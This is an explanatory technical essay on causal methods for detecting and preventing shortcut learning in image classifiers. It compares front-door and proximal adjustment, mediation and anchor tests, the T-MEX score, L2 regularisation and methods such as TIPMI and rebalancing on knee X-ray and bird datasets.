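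Guo and colleagues give three sets of conditions, each of which is enough to identify the effect:

- **First set.** Given U, Q₁ must be unrelated to X, M and Q₂, but it may be directly related to Y. Q₂ may be directly related to X, but not to M or Y. The genetic tests meet these conditions.
- **Second set.** Q₁ may be directly related to X as well as Y, and Q₂ may be directly related to M but not to X or Y.
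- **Third set.** The rules about which variables the proxies may be related to are stricter, but the data then determine the whole joint distribution, including U, apart from the names of its values.

All three sets also require completeness, which means that the proxies vary enough with U to reflect every relevant difference in it. For example, a yes-or-no test cannot distinguish three genotypes. The analyst cannot test completeness with the data and has to argue for it from knowledge of the subject. The first two sets also require that equations like the ones above have solutions.

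In simulations with yes-or-no variables, the true effect was 0.258. The average estimates were:

| Method | 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases | 6,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary front-door | 0.159 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Proximal, first set | 0.231 | 0.259 | 0.257 |
| Proximal, second set | 0.237 | 0.259 | 0.258 |
| Proximal, third set | 0.163 | 0.242 | 0.249 |

The ordinary front-door estimate converged to the wrong value as the sample grew. The proximal estimates approached the correct value but were much noisier in small samples. With 1,000 cases, the reported biases and variances imply a typical error of about 0.13 for the first proximal method and 0.10 for ordinary front-door adjustment. With 3,000 cases, the implied error fell to about 0.03 for the proximal method and stayed at about 0.10 for front-door adjustment.

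A more elaborate estimator for the third set can tolerate some errors in its component models. With 3,000 cases and a deliberately wrong model of the mediator, it still averaged 0.243, while the simpler estimator averaged −0.181. But with 1,000 cases and correct models, the more elaborate estimator averaged 2.6 × 10¹¹, because some runs divided by numbers close to zero. Setting a minimum size for those numbers lowered the average to 0.333.

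The simulated data satisfied all three sets of conditions, so the results do not show what happens when a proxy is invalid. In a real study of smoking, the leaking confounder might be dust at work. A dust reading could serve as Q₁ and a job title as Q₂, provided the job affects tar and cancer only through dust and smoking. If the job also determined access to medical care, Q₂ would be invalid.

The method has more basic limits for image classifiers. Guo and colleagues assume a yes-or-no treatment, which an image is not. An analyst also has to suspect a particular leak before looking for its proxies, so the method loses some of its protection against shortcuts that nobody has noticed. And it does not apply to diagnosis from an X-ray, because the image has no effect on the disease. A cleaner mediator is the better remedy in that case, for example one obtained by having readers measure each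 joint on a cropped image without the box or the hospital's name. Cropping would not remove the influence of image quality, which affects the joint as much as the rest of the picture.

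## Testing the assumptions with data

An analyst can check positivity by counting the cases with each combination of X and M, and can see whether M varies with X. But data on X, M and Y alone cannot refute full mediation or reveal a hidden confounder of M. For example, any table of cancer rates by smoking and tar can fit the front-door graph perfectly, with smoking affecting cancer only through tar and nothing confounding tar, if an unobserved factor decides who smokes and also changes cancer risk by whatever amounts the table requires. Guo and colleagues therefore call the front-door model "saturated", meaning that it places no restrictions on the observed data. Testing for full mediation or for hidden confounding of M requires further assumptions or further data.

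### The 2026 test of full mediation

Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, add assumptions about the treatment. With C for the measured covariates, they test whether

Y ⊥ X | M, C

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among people with the same mediator and covariates, treated and untreated people should have the same distribution of outcomes.

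Their first theorem assumes that the treatment X is as good as random among people with the same covariates, that X affects M, that no effects run backwards (from Y to M, for example), and that no two causal paths cancel exactly. The independence then holds if and only if M fully mediates the effect and no hidden variable affects both M and Y. A direct effect would leave a difference in Y between treated and untreated people with the same M. A hidden common cause of M and Y would also leave a difference, because M is then a collider, and holding it fixed links the treatment to that cause.

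For treatments that are not random, a second theorem shows that the independence also rules out hidden confounding of X and Y, other than through M, but not hidden confounding of X and M. If a genotype affects smoking and tar but not cancer directly, it gives no further information about cancer once we know how much tar a person has. The test therefore cannot detect this confounding, although it biases the estimated effect of smoking on tar.

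In practice, the researchers compare the average outcomes of treated and untreated people with the same M and C. If d is the difference, the test estimates E[d²] + E[d], which is zero if d is zero everywhere. It is also zero if d is −1 everywhere, so the test would miss a direct effect that lowered every outcome by exactly one unit. Changing the units of Y would reveal the effect.

The table shows how often the test rejected at the 5% level in 1,000 simulations with 200 covariates. Each hidden confounder explained 20% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the variables it affected.

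| What the simulation contained | 1,000 cases | 4,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Hidden confounder of M and Y | 28.2% | 73.6% |
| Direct effect, 20% of the total effect | 20.8% | 83.5% |
| Hidden confounder of X and M | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Hidden confounders of X and M and of X and Y | 91.5% | 100% |

With 1,000 cases, the test would usually pass a mediator that misses a fifth of the effect.

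A rejection is also ambiguous. Huber and colleagues reanalysed a randomised trial in Pakistan in which therapy for depressed mothers had increased the women's control over household finances. They tested whether this effect ran entirely through having a grandmother in the home and a better relationship with the husband. The test rejected this (p = 0.013), but an earlier test by Kwon and Roth, which allows hidden confounders of M and Y, did not (p = 0.654). The therapy may have worked in other ways too, such as by raising the women's confidence, or a hidden confounder such as resilience may have affected both the mediators and the outcome.

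### When back-door and front-door estimates agree

Another test is to compare the back-door and front-door estimates of the effect, but the two can agree and both be wrong. Huber and colleagues prove that they agree whenever the independence holds. Suppose a genotype (U) affects smoking (X) and tar (M) but not cancer, so that the probability of tar is 0.1 + 0.6X + 0.2U and that of cancer is 0.1 + 0.4M. The genotype is as common as before and affects smoking in the same way. The true effect of smoking is 0.24, but front-door adjustment and a plain comparison of smokers and non-smokers (back-door adjustment with no covariates) both give 0.29.

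The estimates can also agree when mediation is incomplete, because direct effects at different levels of M may cancel. Suppose 20%, 30% and 50% of smokers have light, medium and heavy tar, compared with 50%, 30% and 20% of non-smokers. If smoking directly raised the risk of cancer by 9 percentage points at light and heavy tar and lowered it by 21 points at medium tar, the two methods would give the same answer. This example is contrived. With enough data, the independence test would detect these direct effects. Huber and colleagues show that agreement implies independence if the effects of X and M on Y simply add up, an assumption they consider unrealistic in many applications.

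### Why the test does not transfer to shortcuts

In the original smoking example, mediation is complete, yet the cancer rate among people with tar is 0.82 for smokers and 0.58 for non-smokers. A test of whether smoking and cancer are independent given tar would reject independence because the genotype affects both smoking and cancer. Front-door adjustment is designed for this kind of confounding, so the test should reject whenever the adjustment is needed. If the data pass, the back-door and front-door estimates agree and front-door adjustment adds nothing.

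The knee X-rays pose the same problem as Lin and colleagues' coloured digits. Among knees with the same joint space, the diagnosis still depends on the image because the black box is correlated with the diagnosis. Bony spurs could produce the same dependence. In the earlier invented example, 75% of wide joints with a box were arthritic. If spurs occurred at the same rates as the box, the numbers would be identical. A model should ignore the box and use the spurs, but we cannot tell from one dataset of diagnoses, joint measurements and this extra feature whether the feature is a box or a spur.

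Recording the shortcut makes some tests possible. *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects* (2026) reformulates conditional independence as a prediction problem. If independence holds, the outcome should not help predict the treatment once the control variables are known. In the knee example, we could test whether the diagnosis helps predict the box once we know the joint space. If it does, the box is a potential shortcut, but this is not evidence against the mediator.

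A better test of the mediator is whether M ⊥ V | Y. In the anti-causal graph, the joint space and the box should be unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis. If they are related, the box or something that goes with it may have affected the measurements. However, a hospital that uses the box might also treat more advanced arthritis, which would produce the same relationship when the diagnosis is recorded only as yes or no. Passing the test does not rule out shortcuts that nobody recorded.

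### Anchor variables

Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, test the front-door premises with a fourth variable, which they call an anchor. The anchor, A, must be associated with X without being an effect of X, and it must still be associated with Y when X and M are held fixed. If it has no direct effect on Y and the front-door premises hold, then

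Σₓ P(y | m, x, a) P(x | a)

has the same value for every a. This is a Verma constraint, an independence that appears only after reweighting the data. The sum gives the distribution of Y if somebody set M to m among people with A = a. Once tar is fixed, for example, a variable that affects cancer only through smoking can no longer make any difference.

Suppose the anchor is whether cigarettes were cheap where a person grew up. This was true for half the population and unrelated to the genotype. Cheap cigarettes raise the probability of smoking by 0.1, and expensive ones lower it by 0.1. The next table applies the test to two explanations of the smoking data that we could not tell apart without an anchor. Its cancer rates are for people with tar.

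| Explanation and price | Share who smoke | Cancer, smokers | Cancer, non-smokers | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype, cheap | 60% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Genotype, expensive | 40% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Direct effect, cheap | 60% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Direct effect, expensive | 40% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The averages match if the genotype explains the data and differ if smoking has a direct effect, so we can use the anchor to tell which explanation is right.

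Bhattacharya and Nabi prove that the constraint guarantees the effect of X is identified, provided that M lies between X and Y and no independence arises by coincidence. The converse does not hold, because the constraint can fail when the anchor affects Y directly, even if the front-door premises are true.

The real-data example uses hypertension as the mediator between smoking and heart disease, with earlier hypertension as the anchor. The test did not reject (p = 0.5), and the estimated effect of smoking was a 1.4 percentage point increase in the risk of heart disease. But it is hard to believe that smoking harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, so the test may have failed to reject just because it lacked power.

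Power is a problem in simulations too. Guo and colleagues developed a doubly robust version for mediators and anchors with a few distinct values. Its false-alarm rate stayed between 2% and 7% when some component models were deliberately wrong, while one of the earlier tests reached 100%. But with 500 cases, the doubly robust test detected a direct effect 53% of the time and hidden confounding of the mediator only 9% of the time. It needed 10,000 cases to detect the confounding 80% of the time.

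If the anchor affects M only through X, it should also be independent of M given X. *Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (2026) studies a front-door graph that implies both this independence and the Verma constraint. Testing the independence helps with the gap in the full-mediation test, because hidden confounding of smoking and tar would normally make cigarette prices and tar related among smokers. *Testing Identification in Mediation and Dynamic Treatment Models* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2024) uses a similar condition to check whether the effect of a treatment on a mediator is identifiable.

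Anchors are less promising for images. The reweighting divides by the probability of M given the image and the anchor. If the image determines M, this probability is zero for every other value of M. There is also no front-door effect to test in the anti-causal direction.

### A second environment or an edited image

Data from a second hospital can help distinguish a shortcut, such as the box, from a feature the disease produces, such as a spur. At the invented hospital described earlier, where the box appears mostly on healthy knees, the rate of arthritis among wide joints with a box falls from 75% to 4%. If the extra feature is a spur caused by the disease, the rate should stay at 75%. This comparison requires the two hospitals to differ in how the shortcut arises but not in disease severity. A shortcut that has the same correlation with arthritis at both hospitals would look like a missing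 part of the mediator.

Researchers can also construct the second environment. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), the shortcut matches the label in 98% or 100% of the training images for three of the datasets. The 1,000 test images are balanced so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Testing on balanced images shows whether a model relies on a known shortcut, but someone has to label the shortcut to balance them.

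Editing an image allows a more direct test of counterfactual invariance. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) pastes the same bird onto a different background, giving the two versions that the definition compares. If a model's prediction changes, it depends on the background. Image editing can also test for leakage. If a radiologist measures a joint with and without the box and records different widths, the box is affecting the measurement.

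The result depends on the quality of the edit. *FACTOR* (2026) changes brightness, contrast, blur, noise, texture and weather together, and attributes any change in an object detector's output to these non-causal attributes. This attribution is reasonable if the object remains equally recognisable, but blurring an X-ray, for example, can also hide the joint. *Invariance Pair Guidance* uses an image generator to change the apparent gender of faces while keeping their hair colour, and acknowledges that the pairs contain artefacts and unintended changes. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes an earlier method that needs outlines of the foreground objects or boxes around them. Even a perfect edit tests only a shortcut that researchers already suspect.

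### The T-MEX score

When a network computes the mediator, we also need to know whether its output measures the intended variable and nothing else. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose the Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score, or T-MEX, for this purpose. It requires a sample in which the true variables are known:

1. List which true variables each learned variable should measure.
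2. For each pair, test whether the learned variable is independent of the true variable, given all the other true variables.
3. Count the pairs where the test result disagrees with the list.

In the knee example, a learned joint width should depend on the true width when the box is held fixed, but not on the box when the true width is held fixed. If it depends on both, the score is 1. A perfect representation will sometimes score above zero by chance, but its expected score is at most α times the number of independences on the list plus (1 − β) times the number of dependences, where α is the tests' false-alarm rate and β is their minimum power.

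A more common measure is R², the share of a true variable's variation that the learned variable predicts. It is misleading when the true variables are related, because even a clean measure of joint width helps to predict the box. Yao and colleagues show this with 50 simulated datasets of 4,096 cases each, in which the learned variable should measure one of three related variables:

| Learned variable | T-MEX | R², intended variable | R², other two variables |
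|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Insufficiently trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| Deliberately contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

R² for the other two variables wrongly ranks the contaminated version as cleaner than the good one. T-MEX ranks the two correctly, and higher T-MEX scores went with larger errors when the researchers used the learned variable to adjust for confounding.

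They also tested 2,400 models that detect grooming in ant videos from an experiment on how pathogen exposure affects grooming. Among models with over 80% accuracy, those with a score of 1 gave more biased estimates of the effect than those with a score of 0 (p = 0.0047).

T-MEX could detect the student that uses the box to guess the width of a blurred joint, because it tests whether the guesses depend on the box among knees with the same true width. Accuracy at the training hospital does not reveal this dependence. T-MEX would not detect leakage in the expert measurements, since it treats those as the truth. It also counts violations without measuring their size, so in a very large sample a trivial leak adds as much to the score as a serious one.

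### Premises and tests

| Premise | Test | What passing does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | Count cases for each combination of X and M | That rare combinations have enough cases for a precise estimate |
| Full mediation, with no hidden confounding of X and Y | Y ⊥ X given M and C | That X and M have no hidden confounder |
| Front-door premises, with hidden confounding of X and Y | Verma constraint with an anchor | That the sample was large enough to detect a violation |
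| No hidden confounding of X and M | Anchor that affects M only through X: A ⊥ M given X | That M carries the whole effect |
| Full mediation in the anti-causal direction | Y ⊥ X given M, after balancing known shortcuts | That M would also be complete for other patients |
| V does not influence M | M ⊥ V given Y, or repeat the measurement on edited images | That unrecorded or unedited shortcuts have no influence |
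| Recoverability | Predict M from new images | That the predictions do not rely on a shortcut |
| The learned mediator measures only M | T-MEX | That the expert measurements are clean or that M is the right mediator |
| P(M given Y) is stable | Compare it in a second environment | That it is stable elsewhere |
| Counterfactual invariance | Change only V and compare predictions | That the model ignores other shortcuts |

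## Comparison with plain regularisation

Experts need time to measure a mediator, and researchers can only partly test the assumptions behind it with data. Plain regularisation needs neither these measurements nor causal assumptions, and most neural networks are already trained with some form of it. A mediator is therefore worth measuring only if it achieves something a simple penalty does not.

The usual penalty is L2. For a model with weights w, training minimises

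average loss + α‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α is the strength of the penalty. Keeping the weights small makes it harder for the model to fit noise. Setting α to zero gives standard training, which many papers call empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

### Methods that use shortcut or environment labels

Zapzalka and Makar compare TIPMI with L2 and with three methods that need extra labels:

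- **MMD penalties** need a label for V on every training image. The maximum mean discrepancy between two groups is sup (E[ω(Z)] − E[ω(Z′)]), the largest difference in averages that any function ω from a chosen set can find. Here Z and Z′ are the model's internal values for images with and without the shortcut, and the penalty pushes their distributions together.
- **Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimisation) also needs labels for V. It divides the data into groups by Y and V and minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest.
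- **IRM** (invariant risk minimisation) needs to know which environment each case comes from, such as the hospital. It looks for a representation on which one final classifier is optimal in every environment.

In the ±1 model used for leakage, Y and V agree in 95% of training cases, and a clean mediator M equals Y plus noise. Group DRO would give V no weight there, because any positive weight on V raises the loss in the groups where V and Y disagree.

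IRM would need a second environment. If V and Y agreed in only 70% of cases there, the best weight on V, relative to M, would be 0.42 instead of 1.47. No classifier that uses V would be optimal in both environments, so IRM would drop V. If the agreement were 95% in both, IRM would keep V. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains, IRM does not require anyone to annotate the shortcut, but the shortcut's association with the label has to vary between environments.

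Makar and colleagues combine the MMD penalty with weights that balance the data. A case with label y and shortcut v gets the weight

P(y) P(v) / P(y, v)

In the invented knee example, where the box is on 90% of arthritic knees and 10% of healthy ones, each arthritic knee without a box and each healthy knee with one gets a weight of 5, and every other knee gets 0.56. In the weighted data, the box no longer predicts arthritis. But averages over 1,000 weighted knees are about as noisy as averages over 360 equally weighted ones, and Makar and colleagues add the penalty partly to reduce this noise. If no healthy knee has a box, the formula divides by zero.

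Bounding the MMD also gives a proven guarantee that L2 regularisation lacks. If the MMD on balanced data is at most τ and the representation determines Y, then changing the link between Y and V raises the expected loss by less than 2τ. The guarantee would not cover the invented knee example, because joint space does not fully determine the diagnosis.

### What L2 does to a shortcut

Suppose a linear model in the ±1 model receives two inputs, M and kV, where k is how strongly the shortcut shows up. Let a be the weight on M and b the weight on kV. With plenty of data, squared loss and an L2 penalty of α, the weights satisfy

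(2 + α)a + 0.9k·b = 1

0.9k·a + (k² + α)b = 0.9k

One unit of V changes the prediction by kb, so the weight on V relative to M is

kb / a = 0.9k²(1 + α) / (0.19k² + α)

The table gives this ratio, followed by the model's accuracy when V and Y agree in only 5% of cases. A classifier that used M alone would score 0.84.

| Strength of shortcut | No penalty | α = 1 | α = 10 | Limit for large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
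| k = 0.3 | 4.7 (0.05) | 0.16 (0.80) | 0.09 (0.82) | 0.08 (0.82) |
| k = 1 | 4.7 (0.05) | 1.5 (0.34) | 0.97 (0.53) | 0.90 (0.56) |
| k = 3 | 4.7 (0.05) | 6.0 (0.05) | 7.6 (0.05) | 8.1 (0.05) |

L2 never removes the shortcut, although it almost does when the shortcut is faint, because using a faint input requires a large weight. A prominent input needs only a small weight, so when k is above about 2.3, the penalty makes the model rely more on V relative to M. Rescaling the two inputs to the same variance, a common precaution, does not remove the shortcut either, since it gives a limit of 1.8.

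The ratios depend partly on the squared loss, which penalises even correct predictions if they overshoot ±1. Without regularisation, squared loss gives a ratio of 4.7, while the best classifier for the training data has a ratio of 1.47. With logistic loss, the ratio would start at 1.47 but approach the same limit, 0.9k², as the regularisation penalty grows. For k = 3 the limit is 8.1, so a heavy penalty would still increase the model's relative reliance on V.

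Tuning α can remove the benefit for faint shortcuts. Choosing α for the highest accuracy on held-out training cases gives a value of about 1.1 for k = 1 and 0.04 for k = 0.3. Both give a ratio of 1.47, with an accuracy of 0.96 in training and 0.35 after the reversal. A stronger penalty would have been more robust for both shortcuts, but it would have lowered validation accuracy.

*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* analyses linear models in which some features are known causes of the label and others could be causes or shortcuts. It shows that an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, can keep a shortcut and drop a causal feature that is perfectly correlated with it. According to the paper, an L2 penalty can suppress causal features along with shortcuts.

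L2 can increase the absolute weight on a shortcut, although the paper also claims that it never does. Suppose M and the shortcut V have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and Y is M plus noise. With enough data, ordinary least squares gives M a weight of 1 and V a weight of 0. With an L2 penalty of α = 1, the weights become 0.37 and 0.28. L2 spreads weight over correlated features because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. The paper's proof sketch shows that the weights on certain combinations of features shrink, which does not imply that the weight on each feature shrinks.

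Penalising only the shortcut works much better. If the penalty in the ±1 model applies to b but not to a, the ratio becomes

0.9k² / (0.19k² + α)

which does approach zero. For k = 3 and α = 100 it is 0.08. Where the penalty applies matters more than how strong it is, and choosing where to apply it requires outside knowledge. One of the methods in the same paper sets the penalty on each feature to the inverse of its estimated causal effect. The paper warns that wrong estimates can lead the model to rely on shortcuts.

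L2 regularisation does not solve the problem in the causal direction either. In the original smoking example, the penalty shrinks the observed difference of 0.56 towards zero, and α = 0.19 happens to give the true effect, 0.32. But the data fit a true effect of 0.56 equally well, so we cannot use them to choose α.

### Why training finds the shortcut first

A linear model with unlimited data has a single best solution for each α. A neural network's solution also depends on what it learns first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that in one setting a network learns the shortcut but not the real rule.

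Each case in the model has d coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ (XOR), so neither predicts the label alone. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which matches the label except in a small fraction λ of cases. The network has one hidden layer and trains by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights at each step to reduce the loss on a fresh batch of examples.

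The network's weights on the shortcut grow exponentially early in training, and the network soon classifies most cases confidently. Because confident correct answers produce only small weight updates, it then makes little further progress on the XOR rule. After roughly as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% where the shortcut holds and close to 0% where it fails.

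The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so exceptions become vanishingly rare as d grows. For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually also learns XOR, the real rule, without forgetting the shortcut. If so, early stopping, another common form of regularisation, could do harm by ending training before the network learns XOR.

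When a network learns a shortcut faster than the real features, its errors can also help to find exceptions to the shortcut. Just Train Twice, which needs no shortcut labels for training, trains one model and then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first misclassified. If the first model has learned mainly the shortcut, many of these examples will be exceptions to it. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that the method relies on networks learning shortcuts faster, an assumption that had lacked theoretical support.

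### Does a mediator reduce the data needed?

Zapzalka and Makar also argue that TIPMI needs fewer training examples. They first compare it with self-distillation, in which the teacher learns from the whole image instead of the mediator. Their result covers linear classifiers trained and tested on unconfounded data, where the shortcut is unrelated to the label. It therefore concerns how much data a classifier needs to learn the real features, not how robust it is.

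They divide the image into a part that contains the mediator, with length at most B∥, and a remainder with length at most B⊥. The classifier's weight vector has length at most A. They then bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit n random labels:

Self-distillation: at most A√(B∥² + B⊥²) / √n

TIPMI: at most A·B∥ / √n

If B∥ is 3 and B⊥ is 4, the numerators are 5A and 3A, so self-distillation needs 2.8 times as many cases to reach the same bound.

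For the MMD penalty, they assume two shortcuts, only the first of which has labels. The bound is

(A·B∥ + τ₁B₁/‖Δ₁‖ + A·B₂) / √n

where B₁ and B₂ limit the size of the parts of the image that contain the two shortcuts, τ₁ is the MMD that the penalty still allows, and Δ₁ is the difference between the average images with and without the first shortcut. If both shortcuts had labels and the penalty reduced both MMDs to zero, the bound would equal TIPMI's.

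A smaller upper bound on complexity does not prove that the complexity itself is smaller. In this linear setting, however, the complexities can be compared directly. A model that receives the whole image can give zero weight to everything except the mediator, so the models available to self-distillation or the MMD method include every model available to TIPMI's teacher. Their model classes are therefore at least as complex. But complexity only limits how large the error can be, so this does not prove that TIPMI's error is smaller.

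The bounds also describe only the teacher, and the student still has to learn from whole images. The student's error is a separate term in the full guarantee, and a simpler teacher does not necessarily reduce it. The 2026 journal abstract is worded more cautiously than the 2024 workshop version, stating that the mediator methods "can result in better finite-sample efficiency" than common regularisation schemes.

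### TIPMI on birds and knees

For Waterbirds, Zapzalka and Makar used 8,672 landbirds and 2,483 waterbirds. The teachers received each cut-out bird on a black background. The teachers and the student were ResNet-50 networks, which are standard large image classifiers, pretrained on ImageNet. For the knee data, only the student was such a network.

The researchers compared TIPMI with L2, self-distillation, group DRO, MMD and IRM. They trained on data with a strong link between the shortcut and the label, then varied that link at test time. They measured AUC, which should stay the same across test sets if a model ignores the shortcut.

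In the hardest condition, the shortcut matched the label in every training image. On both tasks, TIPMI did about as well as L2 on test data with the same distribution as the training data, and better on all the other test distributions. Group DRO did no better than L2 because two of its four groups had no training images, so it could not control the loss in them. The researchers left out MMD and IRM because neither is well defined in this condition.

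The similar scores on training-like data are slightly puzzling for the knees. On that data, the box predicts the label perfectly, so a model that uses it can reach an AUC of 1. A student that ignores the box could come close only if joint space nearly determines the diagnosis. This is more plausible because the researchers trained on knees of every grade but left grade 2, the borderline grade, out of the evaluation. That grade accounts for 1,928 of the 4,982 knees, and excluding it made the test easier than ordinary diagnosis.

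Another condition added a second shortcut, small black squares in the bird photos and a white box in the X-rays. Zapzalka and Makar report that TIPMI encouraged invariance to multiple shortcuts without labels for them. Mediators should have their clearest advantage over shortcut labels in this setting. *Causally Motivated Multi-Shortcut Identification and Removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) presents a method that can identify which of several candidates are shortcuts, but only among candidates that someone has recorded. Zapzalka and Makar also report that TIPMI needed much less data than the MMD penalty.

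### How fair was the comparison?

TIPMI used information that L2 did not have, so its better results do not show that distillation is the best way to use a mediator. A simpler and natural baseline for Waterbirds would be to use the outlines to cut out each bird, paste it onto randomly chosen backgrounds and train an ordinary L2 model on the results. The background would then no longer predict the species, and no teacher would be needed. This would not work for the knees, because the mediator there is a set of 16 widths, which cannot be pasted into a new X-ray.

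Zapzalka and Makar also tuned the methods differently. They chose settings for L2, self-distillation and TIPMI by overall AUC, and settings for group DRO and MMD by worst-group accuracy. The calculation above shows why overall performance is a poor guide for tuning L2 when the validation data contain the shortcut. Choosing α by worst-group accuracy might have made L2 more robust, at least in conditions where every group has some images. That would require shortcut labels for the validation data, but using such labels is common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group labels to select the final model for every method it compared, including those designed to work without them.

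The L2 baseline was also weak. The researchers tried only strengths of 0, 0.00001 and 0.001, so it was close to standard training. Group DRO may have been weakened too, because a network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss in any group, which leaves little for group DRO to correct. The 2019 paper that introduced group DRO has "the importance of regularization" in its subtitle.

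Privileged information also has a mixed record in general. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (2025), Provodin and colleagues argue that improvements credited to it often come from oddities in the dataset or changes to the model. In their experiments, leading methods failed to transfer useful knowledge from privileged information. This criticism seems more relevant to TIPMI's claim about data efficiency than to its robustness, which comes from withholding the true labels from the student. Self-distillation is a useful control because it has the same two stages but no mediator.

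The artificial shortcuts also favoured TIPMI, since they could not leak into the measured mediators.

### The 2026 medical-imaging benchmark

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested several methods that use shortcut labels. They did not include a mediator method, but their results show how much a simpler approach can achieve. They used three tasks:

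- **Digits:** tell 0–4 from 5–9, with line thickness as the shortcut.
- **Chest X-rays:** detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut.
- **Retinal scans:** detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut.

The shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images and 5% of the images in the reversed test. The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations of label and shortcut during training. The disentanglement methods split the network's internal values into one part for the diagnosis and one for the shortcut, and penalise dependence between them. They measure dependence with either distance correlation, which is zero only for independent variables, or MINE, an estimate of mutual information. Adversarial training uses a single set of internal values and is designed to make the shortcut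 impossible to predict from them.

The first three result columns give AUC on the reversed test. The last three give a simple classifier's accuracy in predicting the shortcut from the values meant for the diagnosis; chance is 50%.

| Method | Digits, AUC | Chest, AUC | Retina, AUC | Digits, leakage | Chest, leakage | Retina, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 80% | 85% | 84% |
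| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 96 | 64 | 93 | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| MINE | 98 | 85 | 97 | 48% | 52% | 53% |

All the networks, including the standard one, used weight decay, which shrinks the weights much as an L2 penalty does. The first row therefore shows roughly what plain regularisation achieved, which was worse than guessing on the chest X-rays.

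Rebalancing alone produced most of the improvement. On the digits and chest X-rays, it came within a point of the best method. On the retinal scans, it averaged eight points below the best, but its results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9. MINE needed no rebalancing, though it took many more training steps because it has to keep updating a second network.

The leakage columns show that a model can encode a shortcut without relying on it much. After rebalancing, the digit classifier's internal values predicted line thickness slightly better than before, yet its AUC on the reversed test rose from 88 to 97. Leakage is still a risk if someone later trains a new classifier on those internal values with biased data.

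The benchmark also tested an MMD penalty, which did badly, with an AUC on the reversed test of 49 for the chest X-rays and 82 for the retinal scans. This result is only weak evidence about Makar and colleagues' method, which compares images with and without the shortcut. Müller and Berens instead used MMD to compare the diagnosis values with the shortcut values. Making those two distributions identical does not make the values independent, because if one set were an exact copy of the other, the MMD would be zero but the values would be completely dependent. This may be why the MMD penalty combined with rebalancing left 98% leakage on the digits and 96% on the retinal scans.

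### When standard training is enough

In other comparisons, specialised methods have often failed to beat standard training. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, say there is no clear evidence that algorithms designed for new domains outperform standard training across standard benchmarks. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that papers introducing a method usually compare it with only a few others, under differing conditions. Independent benchmarks comparing many methods side by side have given mixed results, and standard training sometimes matches or beats the best method.

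These findings are compatible with the large gains in the medical benchmark. A new domain does not necessarily reverse a shortcut, and a weak shortcut leaves many exceptions that an ordinary model can learn from. When Müller and Berens varied the strength of the correlation in the digits, no method gave a substantial gain when the shortcut matched the label in 85% or fewer of the relevant training cases. At 98%, the best methods raised AUC by 25 to 30 points. Qiao and Low's analysis suggests that mislabelled examples also make standard training more vulnerable to spurious correlations.

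### Choosing a method

L2 regularisation is the sensible default for a model that will be used only on data like its training data, where the shortcut is useful. It can also be enough when the shortcut is faint or has many exceptions, but checking this requires test data in which the correlation between the shortcut and the label is different.

If the shortcut is recorded and the data contain exceptions to it, rebalancing is the first thing to try. It is easy to implement and needs no theory about how the disease produces the image. Group DRO or a dependence penalty may improve on it when there are few exceptions. IRM is more suitable when the shortcut is unknown but the data come from several hospitals where the shortcut's link with the label differs.

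An expert mediator is most valuable when the shortcuts are unknown or the training data contain no exceptions to them. Without exceptions, rebalancing has no images to repeat, and L2 does not favour the joint over the box. TIPMI can still work if its premises hold and the teacher's labels do not simply reproduce the shortcut. If either condition is doubtful, the money may be better spent collecting images from another hospital, where the same shortcut is less likely to hold.

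Mediator-based methods still need regularisation. TIPMI's teacher and student networks can overfit like any others, and Zapzalka and Makar tuned an L2 penalty for them too.
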